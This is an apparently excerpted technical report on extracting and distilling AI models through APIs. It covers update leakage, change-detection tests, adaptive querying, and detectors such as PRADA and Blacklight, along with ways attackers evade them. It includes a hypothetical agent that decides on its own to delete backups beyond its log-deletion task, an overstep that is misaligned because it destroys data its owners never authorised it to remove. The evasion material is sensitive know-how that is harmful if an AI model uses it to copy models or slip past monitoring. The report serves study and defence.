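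OpenAI's rates come from simulated attacks, while Anthropic's figure describes what happened on its platform. Anthropic's figure is closer to what a provider cares about, but harder to interpret. Extraction falls when a defence works, but also when attackers move to another provider or pause to look for a new method. It also appears to fall when attackers hide better, since Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the fall doesn't prove that attackers have given up or aren't using other providers.

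Both companies measured themselves, and both have a commercial interest in the result. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic's figures don't come from an independent audit. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its protections will withstand new techniques.

Anthropic also reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, meaning that its safety system wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. That is low for someone asking a few questions a day but less comfortable for software that makes hundreds of requests to finish one task. At exactly 0.1% per request, with independent errors, a task of 200 requests would run into at least one wrongful block with probability

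$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. They probably fall mostly on customers whose work resembles extraction, such as developers who ask a model to explain its reasoning in detail, and most other customers would never notice the filter.

### Students that never see the reasoning

None of these rates measures what a student model can learn from visible answers. OpenAI counted an attack as successful only if it recovered protected reasoning, and Anthropic counted reasoning tokens. An attacker who stored a million final responses without trying to extract the reasoning would not be counted in either figure. So a 99% fall in harvested reasoning doesn't mean that the resulting student is noticeably worse. In OpenAI's study, students trained on visible material did better than the others at most compute levels after reinforcement learning.

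An attacker can also have another model write reasoning to go with the visible answers. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind, Trace Inversion, produced better students than training on answers alone and, in some settings, better students than training on the original traces. The invented reasoning has to lead to the answer in a way the student can learn from, but it doesn't have to match the teacher's hidden text.

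This substitute has limits. The earlier method did worse on programming, which TraceForge links to mismatches in style and format. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* cites a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues which found that telling a model to justify a given answer can produce poor training data. A model given the answer can write a plausible argument that skips the difficult step. Answer quality also matters, because a correct proof or a working program gives the second model sound material to explain, while a wrong answer leads it to invent reasons for a mistake.

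Hiding the reasoning therefore makes copying less efficient, much as withholding log probabilities does. The attacker needs more visible answers, more training or a second model. To stop a student model from learning at all, a provider would have to restrict the answers that customers pay for.

### What developers and users give up

Binding causes trouble for developers because legitimate software also edits conversations, and these edits look like tampering to the API. A session with a programming assistant may run to hundreds of exchanges, and the text eventually becomes too long or too expensive to send each time. Many integrations therefore use compaction, which replaces older exchanges with a summary. Others insert reminders or change the list of available tools partway through a session.

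Suppose an assistant has completed 40 exchanges, and its software replaces the first 30 with a summary. Anthropic's API would now reject the request because the last ten exchanges still contain thinking blocks and the history before them has changed. The developer can instead have the affected blocks removed, and the model then continues without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

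For a lasting solution, Anthropic offers its own compaction, which summarises older turns and keeps recent ones word for word, and a way to change tools without editing earlier turns. Both are still in beta, and they tie the developer's software more closely to one provider, since a program that used to manage its own history now depends on Anthropic's method. However, an unchanged history lets the API reuse earlier computation more often, which reduces cost and waiting time.

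The check on accounts has a smaller drawback. A team that moves a session to an account that isn't linked to the original loses the earlier reasoning, and the next response may be slower and use more tokens. Anthropic automatically links accounts within the same parent organisation, so most companies should avoid this. Customers who trigger the filters by mistake may also have to pay for some of the blocked requests.

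Users who want to inspect the exact reasoning can't recover it by changing their software. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when a model acts on its own. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old log files, and the agent decides that the backups are unnecessary as well. The exact reasoning might reveal the plan several steps before the deletion, while the record of tool use would reveal it only when the agent issued the command. O'Shei accepts that written reasoning isn't always reliable but says it is often the first sign that something is going wrong.

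His objection applies more to withholding reasoning in general than to the new defences, because OpenAI's customers normally saw only summaries even before November. A summary helps the company with the log files only if it mentions the backups, and the company can't compare it with the original reasoning to see what it left out.

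## Comparing successive versions of a model

The attacks so far have targeted a single version of a model. But providers retrain their models, and an attacker who queries a model before and after an update can compare the answers. Both versions share most of what they learned in the original training, so differences between their answers come mainly from the data used in the update, which may include private emails or customers' messages.

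### What an update gives away

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, defined a score for this comparison. Let $M$ be the old model, $M'$ the updated one, and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the tokens of a phrase. The differential score is

$$DS = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( p_{M'}(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) - p_M(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \Big)$$

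Each term is the change in one token's probability given the tokens before it. A relative version of the score divides each change by the old probability, which gives more weight to rare words.

Suppose a company updates an email-writing assistant on its staff's messages. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Phrase | Old probabilities | New probabilities | Differential score | Relative score |
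|---|---|---|---|---|
| see you tomorrow | 0.02, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.61, 0.29 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Project Heron delayed | 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 | 0.002, 0.051, 0.21 | 0.251 | 71 |

Under the updated model, "see you tomorrow" is still about 165 times as likely as "Project Heron delayed". An attacker who searched only that model for likely phrases would probably miss "Project Heron delayed", even though its differential score is far higher.

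The attacker can find the phrase without guessing it in advance by running a beam search, which scores every possible first token, keeps the best, extends each of those with every token in the vocabulary, and repeats. The search requires the full probability distribution from both models at the same time, far more than commercial APIs now return.

To test the search, the researchers planted invented five-word phrases in the updated model's training data. In 20 million tokens from Reddit, five copies of a phrase made of rare words scored 2.83 out of 5. A phrase that mixed rare and common words scored only 0.23 with five copies but 3.04 with fifty. The search recovered most of the planted phrases without hints.

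They also added real messages from a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics. The sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the messages and never in the Reddit data. Given only the word "Turkey", the search ranked this sentence second. An equivalent search of the updated model alone did not place it in the top 10,000.

However, a high score doesn't prove that a phrase was in the update. "Arab governments invaded Turkey" scored slightly higher than "Little resistance was offered", even though the first never appeared in the messages and the second appeared 12 times. The search therefore reveals an update's subject better than its exact wording.

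The amount of leakage also depends on how the provider trains the new version. The name of a research centre, which appeared in many email signatures, had a relative score of about 100 when the researchers retrained the model from scratch and 277 when they continued training the old model on the new messages alone. Mixing in harmless public data barely reduced the leakage from retraining. A further round of training on public data worked much better, cutting one planted phrase's score from 3.27 to 0.26, as long as the attacker never saw the intermediate model.

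Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried two other defences. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, reduced a planted phrase's score from 3.94 to about 0.002. But the model's next-word prediction accuracy fell from 23% to 13% or less. Returning only the most likely tokens from the updated model also reduced the leakage, without making those predictions less useful.

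Classifiers leak information about their updates too. In *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019), the attacker sends the same 100 inputs to a classifier before and after an update and subtracts the scores, which gives 1,000 numbers for a classifier with ten classes. To interpret them, the attacker builds a similar classifier, updates it in 10,000 different ways with known examples, and trains another model to link the score changes to the examples that caused them.

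When the update consisted of a single example, the attack identified its label with the following accuracy:

| Data | Attack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram users' visits to places in New York | 97% | 29% |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 96% | About 10% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 68% | About 10% |

With 100 new photographs in the update, the attack correctly named the most common label only 29% of the time, still almost three times the rate for guessing. Salem and colleagues also reconstructed the new examples, and did so more accurately than their baseline methods. The attack uses only 200 queries to the provider's model, so a limit on queries would hardly affect it.

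Both studies used models far smaller than today's commercial ones. Salem and colleagues also continued training on the new examples alone, which tends to leak more than retraining. A commercial update may involve billions of tokens and several kinds of training, which probably makes any one document harder to find.

### Noticing that a model has changed

Providers announce major releases, but they also make smaller changes without notice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that detects such changes from text alone. The tester collects answers to the same prompts at two different times and calculates

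$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are old answers, $z$ and $z'$ are new ones, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two old answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer and a new one should also match at about 20 positions, which makes the result zero. If they match at only 12, the result is 20 + 20 − 24 = 16. The tester then shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times to see how often chance alone gives a result that large.

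In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as a watermark or quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save money. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

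Log probabilities make the test much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes each request alongside others, so the method compares averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost \$0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with \$146 for the test on sampled text.

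The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of when models changed. Two of the hosting companies they asked declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoids the need for them by looking for prompts at which two tokens are tied as the most likely next token. Suppose an update raises one of the tied logits by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, the softmax multiplies the gap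 between the logits by 1,000, and the token's probability rises to more than 99.99%, so a tester who used to see both tokens will almost always see only one.

Rounding and small variations in the hardware's calculations make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. They then monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one.

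A provider therefore can't hide an update just by withholding log probabilities. Fixing the temperature might work better against this method, which needs a temperature close to zero. But an attacker who detects a change can't tell from these tests whether it came from new training or new hardware, and recovering text from an update takes much more information than detecting the update.

Customers and auditors rely on the same tests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test by Gao and colleagues to check "shadow" APIs, which resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. A pass would have been weaker evidence, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tries. A provider that blocked repeated short queries to frustrate attackers would also make model substitutions harder to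 detect.

### Whether commercial services became harder to copy

An update can also change how easily an attacker can copy a model. Liang and colleagues studied this with an archive of answers that commercial classifiers gave between 2020 and 2022. They trained student models on each year's answers and measured the fidelity of these models. For Microsoft's facial-expression service, fidelity rose by 5.93% on one data set between 2020 and 2021, but by only 1.10% and 0.38% on the other two. For Amazon's text-sentiment service, it fell by 2.43% over the same period, but the change was not statistically significant.

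The researchers found no clear trend and attributed the changes mainly to ordinary model updates, not to new defences. The accuracy of Microsoft's model on the first data set had risen by 3.03%, and the researchers suggested that the updated model was easier to imitate because it fitted this kind of picture better.

This is indirect evidence about defences, because the archive recorded only the highest confidence score for each answer, and the researchers had to divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes. The archive would not show whether a service had started to round or hide its other scores. The results also are not evidence about language models, but they show that a measurement of how easily an attacker can copy a service may not hold after the next update.

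### Several versions at once

Providers often offer several versions of a model at the same time, and an attacker can choose among them. How useful each one is depends on what it shares with the newest model:

| Version | What it is likely to share with the newest model |
|---|---|
| An older snapshot | Much of the training data and many abilities, but not the latest improvements |
| A smaller sibling | Style and many abilities, especially if the provider distilled it from the larger model |
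| A copy on another company's cloud platform | All the weights, if it is the same version |

If several versions of a model share the behaviour or secret that an attacker wants, the cheapest route to it determines how well it is protected. Suppose it would cost \$50,000 to collect enough answers from the newest model, \$10,000 from a copy on a cloud platform with weaker monitoring, and \$2,000 from an older snapshot, and that all three would produce equally good student models. The attacker would use the snapshot and pay \$2,000, even if the provider doubled the cost of attacking the newest model. Closing the snapshot would raise the attacker's cost to \$10,000. The encrypted reasoning that attackers moved between models in summer 2026 was likewise only as safe as the least protected model that would accept it.

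This reasoning applies only to what the versions share. An attacker who steals an old model's projection matrix doesn't get the new model's matrix, because further training changes the weights. But if a business moves its chatbot to a new model and keeps the same system prompt, anyone who extracted the prompt from the old version already has it.

New abilities are the main reason to attack the newest version. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company released a new model while the Chinese AI developer MiniMax was running a distillation campaign against Claude, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The provider's safeguards have to work from the day of release, because an attacker who already has accounts and prompts may only need to change the model's name in each request.

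The other half of the traffic may have stayed on older models because they were cheaper, because they were good enough for some tasks, or because MiniMax had not finished switching. Anthropic doesn't explain why, and it doesn't say that MiniMax compared the old and new models' answers. The report is evidence that distillers quickly target new abilities, but not that they use differential attacks.

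Anthropic also says the proxy services that distillers use spread their traffic across its API and third-party cloud platforms. A control that covers only the provider's own API would not stop queries to the cloud copies, which may be the same model.

### Retiring old versions

A provider can retire a weak version, but many customers depend on old versions staying the same. In their work on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues list developers who want to avoid unexpected faults, researchers who need to repeat experiments, and regulators who assess a model once and assume that the API will keep serving it. If a hospital has spent six months testing a model that summarises patients' notes, a replacement that scores higher on general benchmarks may still make new mistakes on those notes.

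Retiring the old model also protects against some comparisons better than others. The beam search for added phrases needs both models online, because each step depends on probabilities from both. Salem and colleagues' attack needs only one at a time, so an attacker who saved the old classifier's 100 answers could still carry it out after the provider shut that version down. Distillation would also still work if the attacker had already collected the old model's answers.

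A provider may often do better to keep the old weights but give them the newest model's interface restrictions. Removing log probabilities from an old snapshot, for instance, leaves its text unchanged, so most customers would not need to test their software again. New filters are more disruptive because they block or alter some answers. A provider could also limit an old version to customers who already use it, which would keep the model stable for them without opening it to every new account.

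Deletion requests are a stronger reason to retire old versions. If a company retrains a model without someone's messages at that person's request, the old version still contains traces of them. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that releasing the new version can then expose the person's data, because anyone with access to both versions can look for what the company removed. Keeping the old version online for stability would defeat the purpose of the request.

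## Choosing each query from earlier answers, and how it is detected

Suppose a model approves any application that scores above a secret threshold between 0 and 1, and returns only "approve" or "refuse". An attacker who must write every query in advance needs 999 evenly spaced scores to locate the threshold to within 1/1,000. Reading each answer before choosing the next query reduces this to ten queries, because the attacker can halve the remaining range each time and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

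Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers is called adaptive querying. An attacker can also send queries in batches and read the answers between batches:

| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Pausing just once to read the answers saves 94% of the queries.

### Extraction as active learning

In active learning, a learning program chooses which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that extraction is almost the same problem. The provider's model labels the examples, and the attacker pays for each label.

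In the threshold example, the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$ when they are chosen at random and like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with binary search. For a linear classifier with $d$ features, the numbers are roughly $d/\varepsilon$ and, under some assumptions about the data, $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With 50 features and an error of 0.001, that is about 50,000 examples compared with 500, ignoring constants.

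An attacker also has more freedom than most active learners because they can invent any input. A classifier returns an answer even for a meaningless image that a person would struggle to label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used invented inputs and saw only labels, yet they extracted most of the linear classifiers they tried with about 900 queries each, which cost \$0.09 at Amazon's prices.

A neural network has no single threshold to find, so the attacker looks for the inputs most useful for training a copy. In an attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker sends a few natural images, trains a rough copy on the answers, and uses the copy to find the change to each image most likely to alter its classification. The attacker then sends the altered images, retrains the copy and repeats. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) ran this attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, starting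 with ten natural images of each digit. After 102,400 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 95.1% of test images, and an improved version of the attack reached 97.9%.

### When a large pool of prompts is enough

Juuti and colleagues also found that natural images taught the copy more per query than altered ones. An attacker with plenty of natural images may therefore have little need to adapt. In an attack called Knockoff Nets, the attacker simply sends a large collection of photographs and trains on the answers. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated it with 100,000 random photographs from ImageNet:

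| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, 256 classes | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Birds, 200 species | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Objects, 10 classes | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The copies did well partly because the researchers built both target and copy from networks already trained on ImageNet. When they trained a traffic-sign target from scratch with a different design, the target was 91.5% accurate and the copy 54.5%. The pool of images also has to be varied. With retina scans as the queries, copies of the other four targets were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate.

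*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) goes further, arguing that the very low query counts in the extraction literature are mostly due to data the attackers already had. The house-number classifier described earlier fits this, since an attacker who needed only 250 queries also had all the training images.

Adaptivity helps most when each answer narrows the search for one hidden thing, such as a threshold or the text behind an embedding. Vec2Text, for example, recovered text far better when it was given the embeddings of its own guesses. Adaptivity helps less in distilling a language model, because the attacker usually wants many good answers on many subjects and can send a million suitable prompts in any order. Some adaptation still helps, such as repeating a question after a wrong answer.

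### Searching for near-duplicates

A query that looks harmless alone may look suspicious beside the thousand before it. Stateful detection means judging a query together with earlier queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a detector of this kind to catch attackers who alter a picture little by little until a classifier mislabels it. Such attackers send thousands of nearly identical pictures. The detector works as follows:

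1. It converts each picture an account sends into a short list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar lists to a picture and to slightly rotated or brightened copies of it.
2. It finds the 50 stored pictures closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack.
4. The provider closes the account and clears its history.

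Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if a customer sent them all in random order. In their tests on CIFAR-10, one attack took an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, while another took 14,720 and triggered 288. Both were detected about once every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored pictures before it can judge another, so it caught these attacks almost as often as it could. Both attacks still succeeded every time, so the protection comes from the cost of opening a new account after each detection.

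*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each picture with recent pictures from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't hide an attacker's earlier queries. It reduces each picture to a fingerprint because comparing whole pictures would be far too slow. On the researchers' server, checking one ImageNet picture against a million others took 23 minutes. To make the fingerprint, Blacklight rounds the pixel values, takes every run of 20 consecutive values, and applies a hash function, which turns each run into a number that nobody can practically reverse. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs, and Blacklight keeps 50 of the resulting numbers. A small change to the picture affects few runs, so most of the fingerprint stays the same.

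Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack but one. That attack makes larger changes at the start, and Blacklight flagged about 62% of its queries on handwritten digits and 64% on traffic signs. No attack succeeded when the system rejected every flagged query. The provider controls the false positive rate by choosing how many numbers two fingerprints must share to count as a match. The fingerprints of 1,000 ordinary pictures hardly overlapped.

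Neither detector was built to catch extraction. Both might flag the attack by Papernot and colleagues, which sends altered versions of earlier images, but they would probably miss an attack that sends 100,000 different photographs, because few of those are near-duplicates. They also can't detect searches that an attacker runs on a copy of the model.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) proves that lowering the false positive rate of such detectors also lowers their highest possible detection rate. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers who adapt to the detector have defeated several similarity-based schemes.

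### PRADA: the pattern of distances

PRADA aims to detect model extraction. It relies on the observation that distances between randomly chosen inputs roughly follow a normal distribution. An attacker who alters images by a fixed amount produces many distances of nearly the same size, which appear as spikes in the distribution of distances.

For each new image from a customer, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that received the same label. (To save memory, it compares the new image with only a selection of the earlier ones.) Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

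$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar{x}$ is the mean distance, and $a_i$ are constants that depend on the number of distances. For three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 give $W = 1$, while 1, 1 and 3 give $W = 0.75$. PRADA reports an attack when $W$ falls below a threshold that the provider chooses.

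Juuti and colleagues tested it on classifiers for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The last three columns give the number of queries before detection.

| Target and threshold | False positives | Papernot attack | Improved attack | Tramèr attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | 5,560 |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | Missed | 5,020 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | Missed | 5,020 |
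| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one group | 430 | 440 | 5,020 |

PRADA made most of its detections soon after the attacker switched from natural or random inputs to specially chosen ones, and it has no such change to detect if the attacker never switches. In the attack on the digit classifier, for example, the switch came after 100 queries and PRADA raised the alarm 20 to 30 queries later.

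The threshold that caught every attack on traffic signs also triggered many false alarms on one group of legitimate queries, which the researchers left out of the 0.1% figure. These queries simulated a car approaching a sign and sending 30 pictures of it from shorter and shorter distances. They triggered false alarms because pictures of the same sign are much more alike than pictures of different signs. The researchers concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

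### Judging windows of language-model traffic

PRADA worked poorly when Liu and colleagues applied it to text. It raised alarms on 51.6% of honest users' streams and only 49.0% of attackers', so an alarm told the provider nothing. Their own detector asks whether a whole window of traffic differs from normal traffic:

1. It collects 1,500 queries, from one account or from many.
2. It turns each query into an embedding.
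3. It compares the window with 20 batches of past honest queries and averages the results. The comparison uses MMD, the statistic described earlier for detecting changes to a model, with $k$ now measuring how close two embeddings are.
4. It flags the window if the average exceeds a threshold.

The provider sets the threshold by comparing pairs of honest batches 1,000 times and taking the value that 95% of the results fall below. Averaging over 20 batches removes much of the random variation, so the measured false positive rate was 0.3%, not the 5% this threshold might suggest. With only one batch, the rate was 5.3%.

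The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and honest queries. The table compares it with PRADA, adapted to the same windows, and with a method that measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic.

| Detector | False positives | Detection when 5% of the window is hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
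| Distance from the centre | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The detector needs a lot of traffic to detect a small share of hostile queries. In a test on five of the pairs, it caught 74.4% of windows that were 5% hostile when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. An alarm about a mixed window also doesn't identify the attacker. In a 1,500-query window that is 5% hostile, the provider still has to separate 75 hostile queries from 1,425 honest ones.

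The tests were probably easier than real monitoring. In several pairs, the attacker sent text based on Wikipedia while the honest customers sent film reviews or news stories. In another, both sent reading-comprehension questions, but only the attacker put them inside a template. Only the medical pair used logs of real chatbot conversations. A general-purpose chatbot receives Wikipedia text and templates from honest customers every day, so attack traffic would stand out less.

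The provider also needs a record of normal traffic that contains no hostile queries. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of the honest reference queries with hostile ones, the false positive rate rose to 62.7%, and the detector caught only 0.3% of windows in which 5% of the queries were hostile. A provider that has unknowingly served distillers could have hostile queries in its record from the start.

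### Can extraction look like normal use?

Atli and colleagues first built their own detector, which checks each image separately for resemblance to the target's training data. For the bird classifier, it caught 93% of the ImageNet photographs and let through 93% of the queries from honest users. For traffic signs, both figures were 99%. For the classifier with 256 kinds of object, they were only 63% and 56%, because ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object.

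Atli and colleagues then argued that a realistic attacker could avoid this kind of detection. Someone who knows what a bird classifier is for can collect bird photographs from search engines or data vendors. If those photographs come from the same distribution as honest customers' photographs, a detector can't use their content to distinguish the attacker from a customer. They concluded that detection can't stop a strong but realistic attacker as long as providers sell large numbers of cheap queries. They recommended more work on watermarking, which lets an owner recognise a stolen model later.

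Liu and colleagues argue that thousands of extraction queries together can shift the overall mix of queries, even if each one may look normal. For example, a customer of a medical chatbot might ask about one illness, while an attacker asks about the whole subject. Honest patients could have asked any of the attacker's questions, but not in those proportions.

This answers the objection only for attackers whose mix differs from normal. If the two distributions are identical, the expected MMD is zero however large the window, and the detector can do no better than chance. So the disagreement is about how closely attackers can match normal traffic and what they lose by trying.

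Liu and colleagues tested this in one experiment, an attack on a film-review classifier. When the attacker chose queries that looked more like normal traffic, detection in windows that were 5% hostile fell from 84% to 70%. But the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%, and the detector still caught every window that was at least 10% hostile. This suggests that blending in makes the copy less accurate, because the queries most useful for copying a model are not the ones most customers send. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better.

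Hiding would also be easier for an attacker who wanted only what normal customers want. Someone distilling a coding model could send ordinary programming tasks, which honest developers also send in huge numbers. The provider would then need signs other than the text of the queries. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company would generate. Matching the wording of normal queries wouldn't hide either sign, although spreading the queries over many accounts might.

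### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a provider receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones, which is close to the upper limit Anthropic reports for its own safeguards.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |

The detector flags 1,899 requests, and only 47% of them are hostile. It makes very few mistakes per honest request, but honest requests outnumber hostile ones by 999 to one. If $\pi$ is the hostile share, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged requests that are hostile is

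$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With 10,000 hostile requests in the million, 90% of flags would be correct. With 100, only 8% would be.

Combining flags can help a great deal. Suppose every account sends 100 requests, so the hostile requests come from ten accounts and the honest ones from 9,990. A hostile account collects about 90 flags, while an honest one averages 0.1. If the provider acts only on accounts with at least three flags, it catches all ten hostile accounts and only one or two honest ones, provided the errors are independent. But real errors, like those of Anthropic's filters, probably fall repeatedly on the same customers. The rule also fails if the attacker sends one request from each of 1,000 accounts, unless the provider can link those accounts.

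The published false positive rates are also hard to compare because they use different units. Chen and colleagues count single queries, Juuti and colleagues count chunks of 50, and Liu and colleagues count windows of 1,500. On a million honest requests, a rate of 0.1% per query means 1,000 false alarms, 0.6% per chunk means 120, and 0.3% per window means two. But a provider that blocked every request in those two windows would reject 3,000 honest requests.

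### Blocking, slowing and checking

How a provider should respond to an alarm depends partly on how much a mistake would harm the customer. In the example with one million requests, rejecting only the flagged ones would inconvenience honest customers 999 times, but most could try again. Closing the accounts that sent them might cut off up to 999 honest customers. Li and colleagues prefer rejection for this reason, and because well-funded attackers can replace closed accounts. But rejection protects the model only if the detector catches most of the attack. An extraction attacker whose requests get through 10% of the time can still build a data set.

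Slowing an account hurts adaptive attackers most, as the earlier example of an hour's delay showed. With the same delay, though, an attacker looking for the secret threshold could finish in three hours instead of ten by sending 27 queries in three batches. Delay therefore pushes attackers towards plans that need more queries, which cost more and are easier to notice. It does little against someone distilling from a fixed list of prompts, unless the provider also limits how many they can send at once. It would also ruin a live chatbot for the honest customers it affected.

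A provider can also ask a suspected customer for more evidence of their identity. This suits an alarm that is wrong about half the time, because an honest customer can pass the check and carry on. How well it works against attackers depends on how hard the check is to pass.

### Altering answers in secret

All these measures reveal to attackers that the provider has noticed them, so they can change tactics at once. The joint advisory recommends that AI companies also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillation queries, so that attackers gain less from what they collect. Attackers may train on these slightly worse answers for weeks without noticing.

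The alterations have to be harmful and hard to spot. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that changes a classifier's answer at random with a small fixed probability. An attacker can average out the errors by asking more questions, which raised the cost of copying a linear classifier from \$0.09 to \$3.65. A defence whose changes depended on the input stopped the adaptive attacks they tried, but not an attacker who learned from random examples. The advisory reports that distillers look for countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect.

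Secrecy also makes false positives worse. In the example above, more than half of the altered answers would go to honest customers. A customer who receives a subtly wrong answer may put it into a program or a report, whereas a refusal would let them complain or use another service. Atli and colleagues point out that deliberately false answers may be unacceptable in some uses, such as detecting malware.

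A dispute in June 2026 showed how customers may react to hidden measures, although it did not concern suspected distillers. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document but did not tell users when it happened.

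Anthropic said it restricted these requests because its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, and because it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States, for instance by optimising their chips. Within a day or so of the release, after AI researchers complained, the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

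Anthropic kept the restriction but no longer hid it. This did not satisfy critics such as Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who thought outsiders should have access to the best model for AI development. But it let other customers know which model had answered them, so they could rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

The safeguard selected requests by subject, including subjects that many honest researchers ask about, while the advisory proposes altering answers only for suspected distillers. Secrecy may be easier to defend for suspected distillers, because a visible warning would help them discard the altered answers, but this defence depends on the suspicion being right. A provider could limit the harm by secretly altering answers only when strong evidence from several sources implicates an account, and using visible refusals or identity checks for other suspected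 accounts.

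## What the queries cost

At list price, $N$ queries to a language model cost

$$C = N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the average numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Output usually costs several times as much as input, and it includes hidden reasoning, which customers pay for without being able to read it.

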